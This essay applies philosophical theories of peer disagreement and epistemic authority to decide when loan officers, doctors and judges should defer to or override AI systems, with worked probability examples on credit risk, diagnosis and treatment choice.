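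In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga gives a general rule for what he calls the equal weight view. Before working on a question, a person should estimate how likely she is to be right if she and the other person disagree. If they then disagree, that estimate should be her confidence in her own answer. Between peers, it is 50%. Elga argues that anyone who favours her own answers more than this will reach an absurd conclusion. After many disagreements, she will believe that she was usually right and the other person usually wrong, and therefore that she is the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

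On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended a version of it in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose two friends work out each person's share of a bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If the correct share is $43, the first friend reasoned correctly from the figures, and the other's mistake does not change those figures. The problem is that the second friend also believes she reasoned correctly, so she will keep her answer too.

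In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly proposes a compromise called the total evidence view. A person should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently, so whoever read it correctly should move less. Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. If two people are 70% and 90% confident of something their evidence counts against, both moving to 80% does not make them reasonable. This criticism is fair, but the two people cannot act on it, because neither knows that she has misread the evidence.

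A loan officer can apply Elga's rule to a scoring system even if the system is not her peer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula introduced with the car loans gives the chance that she is right when they disagree. In the earlier example, she was right 80% of the time, the model was right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, so her chance of being right in a disagreement was 31%.

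Elga's rule also takes account of what a person learns about the particular disagreement. If one of the friends at the restaurant had said that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the other could be confident that he had made a mistake. A loan officer who finds that the model read an income of $40,000 as $40 can likewise be confident that the model has made a mistake.

### Why people and scoring systems are rarely peers

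A loan officer and a model can be equally accurate overall without being peers about a given applicant. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 200 have short ones. The model is right about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, while the officer is right about 84% of each. Both are right about 840 applicants, but the model is more accurate for applicants with long histories and the officer is more accurate for those with short ones.

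Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that philosophers usually identify peers by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias, which are hard to apply to software. They also argue that a doctor and an AI that respond to different signs are independent sources, so they can disagree without either having made a mistake.

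However, a person and a model can rely on different signs without their judgements being independent. A loan officer may distrust an applicant because he seems anxious, while a model gives him a low score because he missed payments. The anxiety and the missed payments may both result from the same lost job.

### Averaging two estimates of one loan

The simplest way to give two probabilities equal weight is to average them. Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants default. For one applicant, the loan officer puts the risk of default at 10% and the model puts it at 30%. Both the officer and the model are well calibrated. The average is 20%.

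If the officer and the model used independent evidence, 20% is much too low. Each found something that makes this applicant riskier than the usual 5%, so the two findings together should push the estimate above both. In odds, the base rate is 1 to 19, the officer's estimate is 1 to 9 and the model's is 3 to 7. The officer's evidence therefore multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1, and the model's by 57/7, or about 8.1. Combining them gives

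1/19 × 19/9 × 57/7 = 57/63

which is a probability of 47.5%. The right answer depends on how the two bodies of evidence are related:

| Relation between the officer's and the model's evidence | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Both used the same evidence, and each is equally likely to have read it correctly | 20% |
| The model correctly used everything the officer knows | 30% |
| The two used independent evidence | 47.5% |

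Averaging suits only the situation in the first row, which resembles the restaurant bill. The difference matters to the lender, which in the earlier example gains $2,000 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default. It breaks even at a 20% risk of default and loses an average of $2,750 per loan at 47.5%.

Averaging does less harm when one estimate is above the base rate and the other is below it. If the officer had put the risk at 2%, averaging the two estimates would give 16%, and combining them as independent evidence would give 14%.

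Defenders of the equal weight view need not average the two opinions. Christensen gives a similar case in *Disagreement as Evidence* (2009), where a doctor is 97% confident about a dose and an equally reliable colleague is 96% confident. The doctor should become more confident, even though the colleague's figure is lower. On this reading of the equal weight view, the officer should treat her own opinion as one more piece of evidence about the loan. To calculate a combined probability, she still needs to know how much her evidence overlaps with the model's.

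### The case for replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than oneself to answer a question that one has reason to believe what it says. According to a view called preemption, the authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons instead of being added to them. Linda Zagzebski defends this view in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), drawing on Joseph Raz's account of why people should sometimes obey an authority without weighing each instruction for themselves.

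The main argument for preemption concerns track records. In the earlier example, a doctor and a language model disagreed about 100 patients, and the model was right about 80 of them. The doctor could not tell which of its suggestions were wrong, so giving any weight to her own reasons made her less accurate than always deferring would have.

The argument fails if she can tell when she is right. Suppose she keeps her own verdict on 20 of the patients and is correct about 15 of them. Her total rises to 90, even though the model is still right in four-fifths of their disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override improves accuracy whenever her chance of being right in that kind of case is above 50%.

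The case for preemption is therefore only as strong as the evidence that people choose their exceptions badly. That evidence is strong for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, but weaker for the suppliers who improved on a credit score when their customers were private companies with little public information.

Preemption also requires the officer to disregard her own evidence. In the loan example, she would adopt the model's estimate of 30%, although her independent evidence should have raised it to 47.5%. Zagzebski's defenders could reply that few people combine evidence this well, and the radiologists' results in the chest X-ray experiment support that reply. But the lender can use a formula to combine the officer's evidence with the model's estimate.

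### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers say that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would exclude a credit formula. Rico Hauswald argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that the role an authority plays matters more. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise his argument, people depend on some AI systems much as they depend on human authorities, because the systems are better informed and their workings are hard to follow.

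Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, disagree. They start from theories that treat expertise as a kind of intellectual virtue and conclude that AI systems cannot be genuine experts. According to *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics (IBME), they do allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar criticism by the philosopher Boisseau. They say the comparison with experts was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. In their view, AI is a new case that may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

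Philosophers disagree more sharply about language models. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. Mizrahi also calls them bullshit machines, which in philosophy usually means that they produce statements without concern for truth. Hauswald asked in reply why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. Mizrahi (2026), in *No Such Thing as Reliable Bullshit Machines*, answers that a reliable bullshit machine is impossible if bullshitting is not a reliable way to reach the truth.

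That answer assumes too much. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, yet anyone can check its readings against another thermometer. Counting how many of a language model's diagnoses are right likewise shows how reliable they are. Unlike a doctor, a model is not accountable, which matters for deciding who should answer for a mistake but does not make a correct diagnosis less likely.

A loan officer needs to know whether the model is better than she is on loans like the one she is assessing, and by how much, without having to settle what counts as an authority. Christoph Jäger similarly defines an authority relative to a particular person, domain and time, a definition Lange (2025) discusses with approval in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. By this standard, the chest X-ray AI might be an authority for a weak radiologist but not for a strong one.

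### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange thinks AI strengthens the familiar objections to preemption. One objection is that authorities do not know everything. When a doctor overlooks something, her patient may notice and mention it. But a user who knows only that an AI is very accurate may assume that its output already takes the user's own reasons into account. The judge in the Loomis case faced this problem because he could not tell which factors were included in the secret formula.

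Another objection is that people who have learned to trust a bad authority may never find out that it is bad. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, and Lange says that AI systems lack such signs of failure. This is too general, because a 50% probability from an image reader indicates uncertainty, although the radiologists who saw such probabilities did not use them well. Lange's point applies better to a system that returns only "approve" or "refuse".

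A preempting user also gives up her own reasons and may get no others in return. A doctor who replaces her diagnosis with an unexplained output doesn't understand the basis for her new conclusion. Durán and Jongsma would answer that evidence of reliability is itself a good reason to accept the output. Even so, the doctor can explain less to her patient and is less able to notice a later mistake.

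That last problem is more serious than Lange's wording suggests. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing it on its authority. The paper concerns laypeople and experts, but a lender faces the same tension. If its officers disregard everything they know about applicants, they cannot notice that a once-reliable model has begun to approve people with forged payslips.

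Lange's alternative is a total evidence view about authorities, which resembles Kelly's view about peers. A user should treat the AI's output as a weighty reason alongside her own. In practice, she defers by default but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
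- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

Hospitals and courts can check for a domain mismatch before any conflict arises. The Google mammography system flagged more women on one model of X-ray machine than on another, and Malaysia applied sentencing patterns from Sabah and Sarawak in Kuala Lumpur. Hospitals and courts can also collect evidence of recurring errors, while a single doctor or judge sees too few cases to do so.

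The exception for a comparable authority is less clear. In the Stockholm trial, when both radiologists flagged a scan and the AI did not, very few of the women recalled had cancer. The AI may therefore still be very likely to be right when two comparable authorities disagree with it, though even a small risk of cancer can justify a recall.

Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, which require sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. The default therefore covers fewer conflicts than it first appears to.

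### Facts the system lacked

The exception for new evidence separates Lange from preemption more than the other three exceptions do. Someone who believes in preemption can agree that a system is not an authority outside its domain, or that it has lost that status after a run of errors. Both are reasons to doubt the system. But a loan officer who cites a divorce or a new job is using her own evidence about the applicant, which she would have to set aside under preemption.

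As Lange words it, this exception still allows most of the overrides that fail, because an officer needs only a fact the system lacked, whether or not that fact predicts repayment. A typical credit formula uses so few facts that an officer can nearly always find one it plausibly left out. The officer who saw 80 exceptions when only 20 were real could have cited an unrecorded fact in every case.

Lange could answer that his rule only permits the user to reconsider. She may ask the AI for a new assessment that includes the fact, or weigh her reasons against the output and still follow it. But if her weighing is unreliable, permitting it is itself harmful.

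A stricter condition would ask how strong the fact has to be. Suppose the lender breaks even at a 20% risk of default (odds of 1 to 4) and the model puts the applicant at 30% (odds of 3 to 7). To justify approval, the new fact must be at least 1.7 times as common among people with this file who repay as among those who default. If the model puts the risk at 60%, the fact must be at least six times as common. The general rule is

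required strength = model's odds of default / break-even odds

An officer rarely knows these frequencies exactly, but to answer the question she has to compare similar applicants who repaid with those who defaulted. The reason "He has just started a job" may pass when the model's estimate is 30% and fail when it is 60%. "The model confused him with his father" would pass in both cases, because the estimate is then about someone else.

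The lender can also record her reason for approving each applicant whom the model would have refused, and eventually learn from the repayments which reasons were good.

### Deference, overruling and a second doctor

Pozzi and colleagues divide the medical debate into three approaches. Under the deference approach, a doctor should generally align her judgement with the AI's. Pozzi and colleagues attribute this approach to Bjerring and Busch (2021), who argue that a doctor has an epistemic obligation to follow a superior system, but worry that doing so may violate the principles of patient-centred medicine. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the AI, but leave her to justify the departure.

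Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different verdicts on a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. They think it is hard to know how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing how it works. Still, it seems reasonable to them for the dermatologist to defer, because the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This is a good reason to defer when the experts make different mistakes, since training on all their opinions can average those mistakes out. But if the experts all make the same mistake, the algorithm will learn it as the correct answer.

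The overruling approach gives the human the final say. The EU AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for people to be able to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules leave open when a doctor should override it. They mention the 2015 roller coaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. The crash involved neither medicine nor AI, so it shows only that overriding a machine can be dangerous. Their main objection doesn't depend on this example, because the power to overrule determines who is responsible, but a doctor who has it must still decide what to believe.

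Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel instead propose a procedure, which they call the rule of disagreement. They summarise it in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*. Under this rule, a doctor may proceed if the AI confirms her diagnosis. If it does not, another doctor may have to break the tie. They think that second opinions divide responsibility, which an AI cannot bear, and that an opaque system leaves the doctor unable to explain a diagnosis to her patient.

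Whether the second doctor improves the decision depends on how similar her mistakes are to the first doctor's. With the earlier accuracies of 90% for the AI and 80% for the first doctor, and independent mistakes, they disagree about 260 of 1,000 patients, and the AI is right about 180 of them. A second doctor, also right 80% of the time, now examines the 260 and the hospital follows her. The table compares a second doctor whose mistakes are independent of the first's with one who repeats half of them:

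| | Independent mistakes | Half of the first doctor's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, and second doctor sides with it | 144 of 180 | 90 of 180 |
| First doctor right, and second doctor sides with her | 64 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Correct decisions in all conflicts | 208 of 260 | 160 of 260 |

If the doctors' mistakes are independent, the rule does better than always following the AI, which would give 180 correct decisions. When the doctors share mistakes, it does worse, because the second doctor too often confirms the first one's error. Two doctors who trained in the same way and look at the same image may well share many mistakes. A hospital could make this less likely by not telling the second doctor what the first one thought, or by choosing a second doctor from a different specialty.

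Kempt and Nagel also warn that a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first could work backwards to a matching one, and so avoid a second opinion. They suggest software that responds only after she has entered her own diagnosis.

### When the doctor and the AI agree

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that Kempt and Nagel require too little justification when the doctor and the AI agree. Two doctors who reach the same diagnosis may have used different reasoning, or one of them may be right by luck, but they can find out by comparing reasons. A doctor cannot compare reasons with an opaque AI, so she has to justify treating its output as confirmation. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, the rule should require another doctor in both situations, and the hospital would save none of the time it hoped to.

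When a doctor and an AI give opposite verdicts, though, one of them is certainly wrong. In the example with independent mistakes, they agree about 740 patients and are both right about 720 of them, or 97%. A hospital with limited staff would therefore reasonably have the second doctor review the cases where they disagree.

Jongsma and Sand are right that the value of agreement has to be shown. Suppose the doctor and the AI keep the same accuracy but disagree about only 120 patients, because they make many of the same mistakes. They then agree about 880 patients and are both right about 790 of them, just under 90%. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, so the doctor's agreement does not make its answer any more likely to be right. She may still feel reassured by it. Pozzi and colleagues, citing other researchers, discuss this error as "false confirmation".

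A hospital can find out which situation it is in by sending a random sample of agreed cases to a second doctor. Reviewing 5% of the 740 would take 37 extra readings, which would preserve most of the time saved but catch only a few of the shared mistakes.

### A small clot and two treatments

Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches wrongly try to settle a disagreement by finding the better authority. They give the example of a 75-year-old patient who arrives at hospital with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries (a pulmonary embolism). Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but the patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut.

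A hypothetical system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with small clots. The doctor, Parker, recommends monitoring without drugs. PE-TER performs about as well as doctors and has compared the patient with similar people who did best on a full dose. Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard that the patient is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them. Studies conflict on whether clots this small need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

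Parker would ignore what she learned from the patient if she deferred to PE-TER, and could lose useful information drawn from other patients if she overruled it. Consulting a second doctor would take time and might lead to a third recommended treatment. Pozzi and colleagues therefore want Parker to identify the kind of disagreement first. The two recommendations may be based on different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or give different priority to the possible harms. Both are cautious, but one guards against another clot and the other against a bleed.

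They suggest that Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of PE-TER's recommendation without following it. Whether that is wise depends on facts about the short course. Suppose the risks per 100 such patients are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Serious harm from a clot | Additional major bleeds | Total harm if both are equally bad | Total harm if a clot is twice as bad |
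|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Short course | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Full dose | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Monitoring is best if harm from a clot and harm from a bleed are equally bad, and a full dose is best if harm from a clot is twice as bad. The compromise, a short course, is the worst option in both cases, but it would be the best in both if it caused only one additional bleed. The disagreement between Parker and PE-TER is no evidence for a treatment between theirs, just as the officer's and the model's estimates were no evidence for a risk of 20%.

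Parker and PE-TER could also agree on every figure in the table and still make different recommendations. She can't discover this from the words "full dose". A system that gave the estimated risks of each treatment separately from its recommendation would let her see whether they disagree about the patient's risks or about how bad a bleed is. If they disagree about how bad a bleed is, the patient could help decide.

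Pozzi and colleagues also say that some disagreements need not be resolved, because they can make people more careful or reveal real uncertainty. But a doctor must still choose a treatment, even if the choice is to wait. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask how to tell which disagreements need resolving and leave the question open. Their example is a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach problem and would send the patient home, while an AI finds a high probability of a heart problem and advises admission.

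A hospital can sometimes act without deciding whose judgement to follow, because both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for action. If sending home a patient with a heart problem is 20 times as bad as admitting one without it, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose the doctor puts the risk at 10% and the AI at 60%. Both estimates call for admission, so the hospital can admit the patient without settling who is right, though the disagreement may matter later, when it chooses further tests. If the doctor's estimate were 2%, the threshold would lie between the two estimates, and the hospital would have to resolve the disagreement before acting.

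Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every type of disagreement, though lawyers have a reason to want one. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls for a structured procedure but accepts that the choice between an algorithm, a second doctor and a shared decision with the patient depends on the clinical context. It also warns that patients cannot be expected to arbitrate between a doctor and an AI when they can assess neither. Both positions are compatible with a procedure in which the answers to fixed questions about evidence, risk and values determine the next step.

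### Advice for lenders, doctors and judges

Preemption comes closest to usable advice in consumer credit. A lender makes thousands of similar decisions, can count defaults, and usually has little reason to think its officers know much that the file omits. A workable version would tell officers to follow the model unless they have a specific, checkable fact strong enough to cross the lender's threshold. The advice is weakest for applicants with thin files, because the model has less evidence about them, and for those the lender normally refuses, because the model has no track record with them. Elga's rule also requires the lender to know how often officers are right when they disagree with the model, so the lender has to let both judge the same applications.

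In diagnosis, a doctor can often get new evidence instead of deciding whom to believe, by repeating a test, examining the patient again or asking a colleague. Kempt and Nagel's rule is practical where there is time and the colleague makes different mistakes, as may be the case with a scan that can wait until tomorrow, but it suits an emergency department less well. For reading images, a formula that combines separate opinions would use the doctor's evidence better than deferring to the AI or overruling it. Pozzi and colleagues' questions are more useful for choosing between treatments, because no test shows how much a patient should mind a bleed.

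A judge has to consider both how likely an offender is to be arrested again and what the offender deserves. She can treat a validated score for the chance of a new arrest much as a loan officer treats a credit model, though nobody sees what the people she jails would have done if free. No system has a track record of judging what offenders deserve, so the argument for preemption does not apply to that question. Neither does Lange's default, which requires demonstrated reliability.

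The equal weight view is little more help to the judge. Elga considers two friends who disagree about abortion and also about many related moral questions. Each thinks the other is often wrong about these questions, so neither regards the other as a peer. A judge who believes that courts have punished drug possession too harshly for years will similarly doubt a system that learned from those sentences. Kelly's advice to go back to the original reasons is the most useful here, even though no later event will show whether she read them correctly. She can find those reasons in earlier judgments and dispute them, but a recommendation of ten months contains only the number.
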